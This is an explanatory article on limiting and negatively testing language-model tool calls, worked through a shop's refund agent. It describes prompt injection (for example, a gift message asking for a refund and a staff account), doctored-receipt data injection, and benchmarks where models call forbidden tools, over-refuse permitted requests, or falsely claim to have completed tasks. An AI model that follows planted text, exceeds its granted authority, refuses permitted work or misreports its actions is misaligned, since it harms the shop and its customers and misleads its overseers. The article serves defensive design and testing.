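# Sandboxing and negative testing of tool calls made by language models

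## How a model's tool call becomes an action

A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with. Developers use tool calls to let models search the web, edit files, send email and pay people. The model only writes the request. Other software reads it and runs the tool, so that software can also reject the request. Developers limit tool calls with permissions, bounds on the arguments, approval steps and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict the files, networks and processes a running tool can reach. They check these limits with negative tests, in which a tester attempts something forbidden and confirms that the system blocks it and that nothing has changed.

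Take an online shop that answers its customers through a support agent, meaning a language model together with the software and tools that let it act. The agent has three tools. `get_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back, and `set_account_role` changes what an account may do, for example from customer to staff. The shop has set these rules:

- The agent may refund only the current customer's orders.
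- A refund may never exceed the order total.
- One customer may receive at most £300 in refunds per day.
- A refund above £100 needs approval.
- The agent may never change an account's role.

Maya, a customer, writes that the kettle in her order 7731 arrived cracked. It cost £45 and she wants the money back.

### From the tool's definition to the refund

Before the model can do anything for Maya, the shop's developer has to describe the tools to it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives a typical format: a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types in machine-readable form. For refunds it might look like this:

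```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund part or all of the current customer's order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

OpenAI's service inserts these definitions as text into the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads along with the conversation. With the strict setting on, the service also makes the model's output fit the schema, which rules out a call with no amount or with text where a number belongs. But a schema that the developer wrote last month can't contain the fact that order 7731 came to £45 or that it belongs to Maya. The words "current customer's" in the description make the model more likely to pick the right order, but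 they don't prevent it from picking the wrong one.

The model reads Maya's message and probably requests `get_order` first. Once it has the record, it writes a second request, for `issue_refund` with an `order_id` of 7731 and an `amount` of 45. No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The response stops, with a field giving tool use as the reason, and the application then has to act on the request.

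That job falls to the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop. The harness pulls out the tool's name and arguments, runs the matching code, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. It repeats this until the model stops asking for tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a system for restricting what agents may do, write the loop in two steps. The agent A takes the latest observation and produces an action:

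cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁)

If the action is a tool call, the environment E runs it and returns a new observation:

oᵢ = E(cᵢ)

The first observation, o₀, is the user's request, and the loop ends when the agent gives a final answer or runs out of steps. The agent can affect the outside world only through E, and Shi and colleagues build their defence on that fact. A tool call also has a fixed structure, unlike the model's free-text reasoning, so an ordinary program can check the call and return the same result every time.

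Errors also go back to the model. If the shop's code refuses a refund of £60 on a £45 order, the refusal becomes the next observation, and the model can try another amount. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to outside software, recommends that applications show the model errors such as an out-of-range value so that the model can correct itself. This helps when the model has made a mistake, but it also lets a model under someone else's influence try again after a refusal.

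A developer can take some of these choices away from the model. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, the application has the order number from an earlier menu, so the tool should be `submit_refund()` with no arguments, and code should supply the number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents the model from naming the wrong order. The shop's customers may have several orders open and describe them in words ("the kettle, not the toaster"), so its tool keeps the `order_id` argument, and something has to check the value the model supplies.

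To pay Maya, the harness calls the shop's payment service and logs in with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If the shop uses the Model Context Protocol, the harness contains a client, which reaches the tool through a server. The standard requires servers to validate every input and control access, but it only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the arguments beforehand. A payment service therefore can't rely on anyone having looked at a call before it arrives.

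Some tools run outside the developer's harness. Anthropic's software runs web search, web fetching and code execution on Anthropic's servers, and it has usually finished before the application sees the response, so a check in the shop's harness would come too late. All three of the shop's tools run on the shop's side, so the shop can check each call before it runs.

### Whose authority is in play

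Access control determines who may do what, and with an agent it is hard to identify the "who". In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity to which a system grants authorisations a *principal*, which makes the principal the unit of accountability. Several parties with quite different authority contribute to Maya's refund.

| Step | Authority in play |
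|---|---|
| Maya asks for a refund | Maya's: she may claim on her own orders |
| `get_order` returns the record | The service account's, which can read every order. Text inside the record, such as a gift message, carries only the authority of whoever wrote it |
| The model writes the `issue_refund` call | The agent's, as the shop's five rules define it |
| The harness forwards the call | The agent's authority gives way to the service account's, because the harness attaches the service account's credentials |
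| The payment service moves the money | The service account's, which can refund any order unless the shop has narrowed it |

The payment service receives a valid login and a request to refund £45 on order 7731. The login would be just as valid if Maya had typed in a stranger's order number, or if text in a gift message had led the model to request the refund.

Published agent software loses this information as well. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of four runtimes, the programs that host an agent, in the OpenClaw family. OpenClaw is an open-source system that connects models to chat channels and tools. None of the four runtimes gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. Siu and colleagues also found no check that relates a tool call to the user's permissions or to the source of the text that prompted it. One runtime,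 IronClaw, keeps a user identifier internally but doesn't pass it to the model. OpenClaw's omission is deliberate, since the project assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That assumption is reasonable for an agent on someone's own laptop, but not for a shop's agent that talks to strangers.

Siu and colleagues consider an action authorised if the user's session has permission for it and the content that caused it comes from a trusted source. Maya's refund meets both conditions. A refund requested in a stranger's gift message fails the second, even if the order is Maya's and the amount is right.

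### Least privilege, default deny and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers that many people shared. In one of their examples, which resembles the shop, an airline reservation agent may book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, but may not print the list of reservations. They offer eight design principles, more as warnings than as absolute rules. Three of them apply very often to tool calls.

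*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the task. It limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. The shop has broken this principle by giving its agent `set_account_role`, even though the agent may never change a role. Removing the tool would be safer than forbidding its use. Few agents have their tools restricted in this way. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the default design as a single principal that can call any tool at any time.

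*Default deny*, which Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses anything not expressly permitted. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the shop bans `set_account_role` by name and a developer later adds a `merge_accounts` tool. The ban doesn't cover the new tool, but a list of permitted tools would block it until someone decided to allow it. Progent applies default deny by blocking any call that matches no rule.

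*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permissions may have changed. At the shop, the system must therefore check whether a refund is allowed even after a successful `get_order`, and knowing an order number doesn't give the caller any permission. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol describes a shopping basket's identifier as "a name, not a capability" (a capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access), so a server with logged-in users should check the caller's authorisation on every call. OWASP, a software-security organisation, applies complete mediation to agents in its guidance *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, and puts the check in the downstream systems instead of relying on the model to decide. A policy gate, which allows or refuses each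 call by fixed rules before it runs, is one way to build such a check.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something that no authorized person requested. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also given the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

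The user's request succeeded because the compiler had permission to perform the write. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to state which one it meant to use for a given write. A support agent is in the same position. If somebody gives it order 7732, which belongs to a stranger, the refund goes through because the service account is allowed to refund that order.

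Hardy also explained that requiring the user to hand over a capability for the output file would have prevented the loss, because the capability would both name the file and prove the right to write to it. Language models are harder to fix because of prompt injection, which is text placed in content the model reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker has no direct access to the agent and plants the text where the agent will come across it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The sender of a gift message on Maya's order could use it to request a full refund and a staff account for themselves. `get_order` would return that message along with the price and the date, and the model would receive all of it as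 text.

Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. In a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from everything before it. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards outside it. Although this is a judgement rather than a proof, a designer loses little by accepting it, because a limit that holds against a fooled model also holds against one that has misread an order. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first on OWASP's 2026 list and excessive agency is third.

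David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the shop's agent from refunding anything on Maya's account after it read the gift message, because whoever wrote the message isn't allowed to do so. The shop would have to keep such messages away from the model that handles refunds, or rely on checks that don't depend on what the model has read. The same post suggests a simpler precaution, which is to log failed tool calls and respond to them, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right.

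Looking for suspicious instructions can miss what Kim and colleagues call data injection, which they distinguish from prompt injection. In data injection, the planted text contains false information but no command aimed at the agent. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds an attacker's guide. At the shop, a customer could send in a doctored receipt that prices the kettle at £95. The model would then propose a £95 refund, which is below the approval threshold, well within the daily limit, and for an order that really is the customer's. To stop the refund, code that doesn't use the receipt has to compare the amount with the £45 in the shop's records.

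## Where permission for a tool call is decided

The shop never wants `set_account_role` to run. It could say so in the prompt, take the tool off the list that the model sees, put a policy gate in front of it, or rely on the service that stores the accounts to refuse the call. These places have different information to go on:

| Place | What decides | What it can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | The whole conversation, including any text an attacker planted there |
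| Tool list | Software that runs before the model does | Who the agent or user is, and the tool's name |
| Policy gate | Fixed rules, checked on every call | Identity, tool name and arguments |
| The service's own check | The service's code | Its own records, such as who owns order 7731, and whatever identity arrives with the call |

### An instruction in the prompt

An instruction is the easiest limit to add. It influences the model's behavior but doesn't guarantee compliance, because the model processes it as text along with the rest of the conversation.

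Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often models break such an instruction. Uppala assembled a registry of 507 tools covering services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its own area. In one of them, somebody who claims to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Fifty tasks name the forbidden operation, fifty only imply it, fifty claim special authority, and fifty put it after a harmless first step. The three models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each did every task under three conditions:

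- **Unfiltered:** the model saw every tool from both areas, between 71 and 182 of them, with no guidance.
- **Prompted:** the model saw the same tools, plus a system message that listed the permitted ones by name and forbade all others.
- **Governed:** a proxy, which is a program sitting between the agent and its tools, removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list.

The unauthorised invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden tool.

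| Model | Unfiltered | Prompted | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The models behind the unfiltered rates in the first column were not told which tools were off limits, although Uppala's abstract says they had explicit instructions not to use them. Those rates therefore only show how often the best-looking tool was a forbidden one. Only the second column tests the effect of an instruction. With it, Haiku's rate fell from 96% to 22% on tasks that claimed special authority, but Qwen's rose slightly, from 52% to 58%, on tasks that only implied the forbidden operation.

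These rates probably overstate the problem, because Uppala's settings forced the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't decline or ask a question. A model's only safe option was to call a permitted tool, even if none suited the request. Uppala later let the models choose whether to call a tool, on a different set of 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the instruction to restrain it, Haiku called no tool for 99% of them, which suggests that forced choice accounts for much of its 11.5% rate. Qwen called no tool for 35% and Llama for only 13%, although Llama had the best prompted score in the main test. Uppala doesn't report how many of the remaining calls went to forbidden tools.

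All three models are small and none is recent, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Other tests also found large differences between models. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a restrictive system prompt cut o4-mini's rate of forbidden calls from 96% to 40.5% on one fixed set of attack prompts. On newly worded attacks, the rate was zero with or without the restriction. Three of the five models made so few forbidden calls that the experiment couldn't show whether the restriction affected them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models against planted text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average and the flagship models 19%, and one flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never did. A company that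 switches to a cheaper model may therefore weaken its limits even if it keeps the same prompt.

A developer can also train a model to use no more authority than a task needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,500 tasks and penalized it for using excess authority. The share of test runs that it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. On an outside benchmark with unfamiliar tasks, however, the trained model chose needlessly powerful tools as often as the untrained one (45% of the time) until a prompt reminded it not to. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission gates, because training can't guarantee enforcement.

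Wrong refusals matter too. Siu and colleagues found that models that could see the user's permissions still refused many requests those permissions covered. An instruction is useful because it saves the agent from making calls that other software will refuse, but the shop shouldn't count it as a limit. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* defines five maturity levels and puts agents that decide what they may do by their own reasoning on the lowest. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an interest in ranking them there because it sells a gateway that makes those decisions instead, but the measurements support the ranking.

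### Taking the tool off the list

The models scored zero in Uppala's last column because the forbidden tools were missing from the list they could select from. Uppala says that the result holds "by construction". It isn't a discovery about models, since any other model would have scored zero too.

Uppala's proxy checks permission both when an agent asks what tools exist (discovery) and when it calls one (invocation). Every tool has a label such as "payments", every agent has a signed token stating its role, and a policy file lists which labels each role may use. At discovery, the proxy returns only the tools whose labels the agent's role may use. At invocation, it checks the role against the label again before passing the call on. Discovery took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine.

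The second check is needed because the model can still write a call to a tool that the first check removed. It may invent a plausible name or copy one from text that an attacker planted. If the gift message on Maya's order contains `set_account_role` and a complete set of arguments, the model can write that call without having seen the tool's definition. If the harness then looks the name up among all the shop's tools, it will find the tool and run it.

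Removing tools from the list can also change how well the agent handles permitted requests. On 140 such requests in Uppala's free-choice test, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the instruction to 82.1% with the filtered list, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, so the changes came from how the models behaved when shown a different set of tools. On the impossible requests, the filtered list helped Qwen, which called no tool for 86% of them, up from 35% with the instruction.

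A bigger limitation is that the shop can only remove a tool completely. It needs `issue_refund` for Maya, but putting the tool on the list allows every refund the tool can make. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes *capability gating*, which determines which tools an agent has, from *per-call authorisation*, which determines whether a call with particular arguments may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic read the published code of three packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three provide capability gating. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails, although a developer can add this.

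Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The tool name was valid and the account number was a well-formed string, so LangChain's normal code ran the call against a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic also sent the same call through ScopeGate, a policy gate written for the study, which blocked it because the account wasn't on the operator's list of allowed accounts.

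### A policy gate on each call

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, is a commercial example. Its gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against a set of policies, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Developers write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids requests based on the principal (the caller), the action (here, the tool) and the resource (here, the gateway), with optional conditions on the arguments.

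AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the order of evaluation. If any forbid rule matches the call, Cedar refuses it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and refuses it if none does. An empty set of rules therefore refuses every call, and a single forbid rule can stop all refunds in an emergency without anyone editing the permit rules.

For the shop, a rule covering refunds that need no approval could look like this:

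```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_pence > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_pence <= 10000
};
```

A real rule would need the gateway's full AWS identifier in the fourth line. The model writes the arguments under `context.input`, but it can't write the tags, which come from the login token sent with the call. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway converts a JSON integer to Cedar's whole-number type and a JSON number to a separate decimal type, so the amount is now in whole pence to keep the comparison simple.

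Suppose this is the shop's only rule for making changes. The model first requests Maya's refund. Then it reads the gift message and requests a staff account for the sender.

| | Maya's refund | The gift message's request |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the token | `support-agent` | `support-agent` |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | `set_account_role` |
| Arguments | order 7731, 4500 pence | sender's account, "staff" |
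| Matching forbid rules | None | None |
| Matching permit rules | The refund rule | None |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The second call fails by default because no rule permits it. A £150 refund would also fail. The tool matches, but 15000 is more than 10000, so the condition is false and the permit rule doesn't apply. In such cases, AgentCore returns the explanation "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies", according to *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, a post on the blog of the software company Classmethod.

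AgentCore uses the same rules to filter the tool list. According to AWS, the gateway leaves out any tool that the current rules would block regardless of the arguments, so `set_account_role` would disappear from the list and `issue_refund` would stay. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* calls listing a "meta action", which Cedar evaluates without arguments, so the gateway may still refuse a call to a listed tool.

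A gate like this guarantees that every call passing through it gets the decision the rules prescribe, however the model came to write the call. According to AWS, AgentCore also fails closed when the gateway lacks permission to consult the rules, refusing every tool call, even those with a matching permit rule. But AgentCore applies its rules only to tools and always lets through the Model Context Protocol's other two kinds of content, prompts and resources. Tu and Tu point out that an agent may also get the same result as a gated call by a route that has no gate, for example by editing a file directly when a gate covers only the command that normally changes it. Operators can also leave AgentCore in its log-only mode, which records decisions without blocking anything so that developers can try out rules on live traffic.

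Cedar also can't enforce the shop's daily limit of £300, because it evaluates each call by itself and four refunds of £90 would each pass. AWS has since extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, which can express conditions about earlier events. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the examples of requiring an approval before a transfer and keeping a running total under a budget. InfoQ (2026) describes a case where three transfers of $2,000 arrive together before any has settled, so a rule that adds up completed transfers counts none of them. The rule has to count requests instead. Dogwood's conditions also cover only the current session. The total would restart at zero if a customer opened a second chat, so the shop has to store it somewhere that persists between chats.

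### The service's own check

The shop's Cedar rule would allow both the £95 refund based on the doctored receipt and a refund on the stranger's order, 7732, because each call has a valid role, a permitted tool and an amount under £100. The rule can't refer to the order's price or owner because neither is in the token or the arguments, but the payment service can look them up.

A check inside the service also covers callers that bypass the gateway, such as a staff script or a forgotten integration. If the service's code is correct, every refund must pass this check. But the service can't enforce Maya's limits if it receives only the service account's login, and AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists this loss of the user's identity as a common mistake. At the shop, the harness should attach proof of Maya's login to the call. If the model supplied a `customer_id` argument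 instead, anyone who had misled it about the order could also mislead it about the customer.

Outside services often offer only coarse controls. Stripe, a payments company, lets its customers create restricted keys that allow only some kinds of operation. Mellafe Zuvic notes that such a key doesn't authorise individual transactions. A key that can make refunds can refund any customer, and the toolkit passes on whatever amount the model supplied. A shop that takes payments through an outside company therefore needs its own small refund service, which checks the order's owner and price against the shop's records before using the key.

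For the shop, the gate can enforce the £100 threshold and, by default, the ban on changing roles. The ownership rule, the order total and the daily limit need stored records, so they belong in the refund service. The prompt should mention all five rules so that the agent can tell a customer why it won't do something.

### Who writes the permissions

A shop knows its refund rules, but an assistant that works across someone's email, calendar and files has no fixed list of rules, because what it needs changes with every request. Writing the rules by hand takes a lot of work even for narrow jobs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested Progent, which matches calls against rules on tool names and arguments, and had to specify the permitted file operations for each type of task.

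*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the user grant permissions in groups, much as on a phone. It takes the groups from the scopes that services already publish for OAuth, the standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf. A scope is a named permission for a set of operations, such as reading calendar events. *MiniScope* ranks one scope below another if the second permits every operation that the first does.

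The agent first submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it means to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Let xᵥ be 1 if the user is to grant scope v and 0 if not, and let cost(v) be the number of operations that v opens. MiniScope solves:

minimise Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to: for every call in the plan, at least one scope that covers it has xᵥ = 1

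Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant too much access. Suppose that scope P opens operations a and x, scope S opens a, b and y, and the plan needs a and b. The narrowest scope for a is P, and only S covers b, so the call-by-call method grants both scopes, which together open four operations. S alone covers the plan and opens only three. Such overlap between scopes is common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one scope.

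If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow them always, once or for the current session, or refuse. Ordinary code then checks every call against the granted scopes, and the agent never holds the user's real credentials. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The new plan needs permission to delete, so MiniScope requests full access to Gmail. The user sees that a reply shouldn't need this and refuses.

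Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on operations from ten real applications, with requests that a language model had written. When they asked language models, instead of MiniScope's solver, to choose the smallest set of permissions, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. The solver also showed that six real connectors had more permissions than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% depending on the type of user, so the more demanding types had to answer many questions.

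MiniScope doesn't protect anything inside a group that the user has already granted. If the user has allowed sending email, an attacker can still get the agent to send a different email, or the same email to a different person. The method also assumes that the user has the right to grant what the agent needs. That is true of someone's own inbox, but Maya can't authorise her own refund because the money belongs to the shop.

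*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out its own permissions. In each of 120 realistic terminal tasks, the model reads the instruction, inspects the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs test whether the agent can finish the job under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

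Leading models often made both kinds of mistake in the same policy, leaving out files that the task required and granting access to sensitive files that it didn't. Making a model more or less cautious would only reduce one mistake by increasing the other. More reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in granting too much access or too little. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list everything it would touch, then remove whatever it couldn't justify. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little access, and attacks succeeded less often against every model they tested.

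*Beyond OAuth* (2026) has an unrelated benchmark of the same name, with 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls. It tests PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of the user's request and opens a permission dialog for any call those permissions don't cover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. It also recommends judging such systems by their wrongful refusals and burden on users, as well as the attacks they stop, because a policy that permits nothing would stop every attack.

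Developers can also find excess permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) withholds a permission that a coding agent's rules request and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. If it can, the permission is suspicious. The result depends on the tests that define completion, because a permission needed only in a rare case will look unnecessary if no test covers that case.

### When the rule is wrong

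A gate enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. For example, AWS's introduction to Cedar states the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but then gives a rule with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. A gate with that rule will always refuse a refund of exactly $500, although the requirement allows it. This error would inconvenience a customer, but one that allowed refunds over the limit would lose money and take people longer to notice.

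AgentCore can draft Cedar rules from plain English and automatically check whether they are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Those checks should catch a rule that allows everything or nothing, but they would probably pass `< 500`, a sensible rule that differs from the requirement by a dollar. Mellafe Zuvic would keep language models out of policy writing altogether, even for rules drafted in advance, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule. That seems too strict for a draft that a person reviews before any customer's text is involved, but it is sound for rules that a model writes during a task.

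A written rule can be wrong, but moving the decision back to the prompt wouldn't help, because the instruction there could be wrong too and the model might not follow it. A written rule at least gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it. But if the policy allows $500 and the rule says `< 500`, a tester who works from the rule will confirm that the gate refuses $500 and record a success. To find the mistake, the tester has to start from the sentence that the rule was supposed to express.

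## What a negative test is and what a pass shows

The shop's rules allow the agent to refund only the current customer's orders. To test this, a tester logs in as Maya and tries to get a £45 refund on order 7732, which belongs to another customer. This negative test passes only if the system refuses the refund and no money moves.

The tester can attempt a forbidden call in two ways. In an *enforcement test*, a script sends the call straight to the policy gate or the refund service, without involving a model. In a *behaviour test*, the tester gives the model a conversation that might lead it to make the call, such as one where Maya types the wrong order number, and records whether it does.

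### The gate and the model can fail separately

Suppose the refund service compares the order's owner with Maya's login on every call, but the model acts on whatever it reads without checking it. The script's call with the wrong order number returns an error, so the enforcement test passes. The model, given the same order number, requests the refund, so the behaviour test fails, but the shop loses no money because the service rejects the request.

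Now suppose the developer forgot the ownership check, but the model looks up order 7732, finds another customer's name and declines the request. The behaviour test passes, but the script still gets the £45. This shop is worse off than the other one, though it would look better to anyone who watched only the agent. Only the model's behaviour protects its money, so a switch to a cheaper model or a staff script that calls the service directly could expose the missing check.

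If a test runs the whole system together and no money moves, either the service refused the call or the model never made it, and the result doesn't show which. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *AGENTS4D*. They planted harmful instructions in the files, web pages, tool descriptions and other material around 76 ordinary office tasks, which produced 328 cases. They ran each case on 20 combinations of model and harness, for 6,560 runs. They judged 1,971 runs safe, but in 543 of those they could neither confirm that the agent had encountered the planted text nor find any sign that it had defended itself. In most of these runs, the agent had bypassed the file, page or tool that carried the text. The 543 runs are not evidence that the model would have resisted the planted text.

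A full run is still worth doing because it can reveal that the harness sends some calls around the gate, but it can't replace the separate tests.

A behaviour test doesn't need working tools, because it only checks which calls the model writes. In 2024, ToolEmu used a language model to imitate the tools' environment and scored the agent's risky behaviour. Imitation is convenient, but no real permission check runs, so a developer can't learn from the result whether the real service would have refused the call. Zhou and colleagues instead ran each test in a fresh container, with their own mail, web and messaging services recording whatever the agent sent them.

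### What to look at after the attempt

A test oracle is the rule or observation that decides whether a test passed. For the attempted refund on order 7732, the tester could use any of these:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's message | What the model told the customer | Whether the model made the call |
| The error returned | That some component reported a failure | An effect that came before the error |
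| The call log | Which calls the model made, with which arguments | What the code behind each call did |
| Records before and after | Whether those records differ | A change that somebody reversed in between, or one in a record that nobody compared |

The model's message is the weakest evidence. Siu and colleagues had a language model classify 500 cases in which models had correctly made no forbidden call. In 10% of them, the model's text didn't indicate that authorisation was the reason. Most often in that group, the model claimed to have completed the task, such as posting a message, when it had never called the tool. Judged by the call log, these cases are passes, but the model hadn't declined anything. Presumably a model can also say it was unable to issue a refund that it had already issued.

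An error also doesn't prove that a tool call was refused. Suppose the refund service pays out but loses its connection before it can reply. The harness records a timeout, and a tester who checks only for an error wrongly concludes that the refund was refused. The tester has to check the payment records to rule this out.

Even a comparison of records can miss a violation. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a script called `audit.py` while editing a document. As a hidden side effect, the script creates a directory, `/tmp/harness/`, that it has no authority to create. A later cleanup step deletes the directory, so the log contains only a harmless-looking script name and the final files show no trace of the directory.

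Their remedy is to write the rule as a statement about the whole run. Let d mean "the directory exists". The rule is then:

G ¬d

G means "at every point from now on" and ¬ means "not", so the formula requires that the directory never exist. Software attached to the harness records every tool call and result, and at each step it looks up the facts the rule mentions, in this case only whether the directory exists. If d is false at the start, true after the script runs and false again after the cleanup, the formula fails because of the middle value. A model checker, a program that tests formulas against sequences of states, returns the verdict, so no language model has to judge the run. Checking only the facts in the rule takes less work than copying the whole file system after every call.

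With this method, the software checks the environment between calls, so it would probably still miss a script that created and deleted the directory within one call. For refunds, the shop's tester should use the simpler method of comparing ledgers. If someone refunds a stranger's order and reverses the payment an hour later, the balance is the same as before, but the ledger has two new entries.

The evidence may also be missing. When the records are too incomplete to support a verdict, Zhou and colleagues call the run inconclusive rather than safe, even if they saw nothing wrong. This happened 128 times, mostly because the export of the agent's files had failed. A test script that treats an empty log as a clean one would count each of these runs as a pass.

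### Whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure

Suppose the gift message leads the model to call `set_account_role`, and the gate blocks the call. Fu and colleagues separate three events that a single verdict would not distinguish: persuading the model to attempt an action, executing the action, and causing the harm. In their example, malicious code tries to download malware with a program called `curl`, but the machine doesn't have `curl`. The action was attempted and executed, but it did no damage.

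Zhou and colleagues decide in advance, for each case, what evidence makes a run unsafe, and the answer depends on the type of harm:

- For leaked data, a hijacked goal or lasting contamination of the agent's memory, they commonly require evidence in an output, a message that left the system or a stored record.
- For destructive actions, either a changed file or a designated destructive command can be enough.
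- For privilege escalation, unauthorised access and snooping around the internal network, the attempt itself is enough, even if the environment blocks it. The same applies to some cases of bypassing a company rule or contacting an outside service.

Under these rules, 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68%) were unsafe. This count includes an unstated number of blocked attempts, so 68% isn't the rate at which agents did damage. In 4,344 of the unsafe runs, the agent also produced the document or other output that the user had requested, so a developer who checked only the output would have missed the unsafe behavior in nearly all of them.

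Counting blocked attempts as failures makes sense in a behaviour test. A model that requests a staff account for a stranger has failed even if a gate blocks the request, and the next developer to connect that model to a tool may not have a gate. Counting them as failures would be absurd in an enforcement test, because the tester makes the attempts on purpose. A tester who runs the whole system should therefore record separate results for the model and the gate. If the gift message prompts the model to make the request and the gate blocks it, the model has failed and the gate has passed. A single score would either hide the attempt or make a shop with a working gate look as bad as one without.

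### Why each refusal needs a permitted twin

If the refund service's password expires, the service will reject every call, including the one to refund Maya's £45, so it will pass every negative test.

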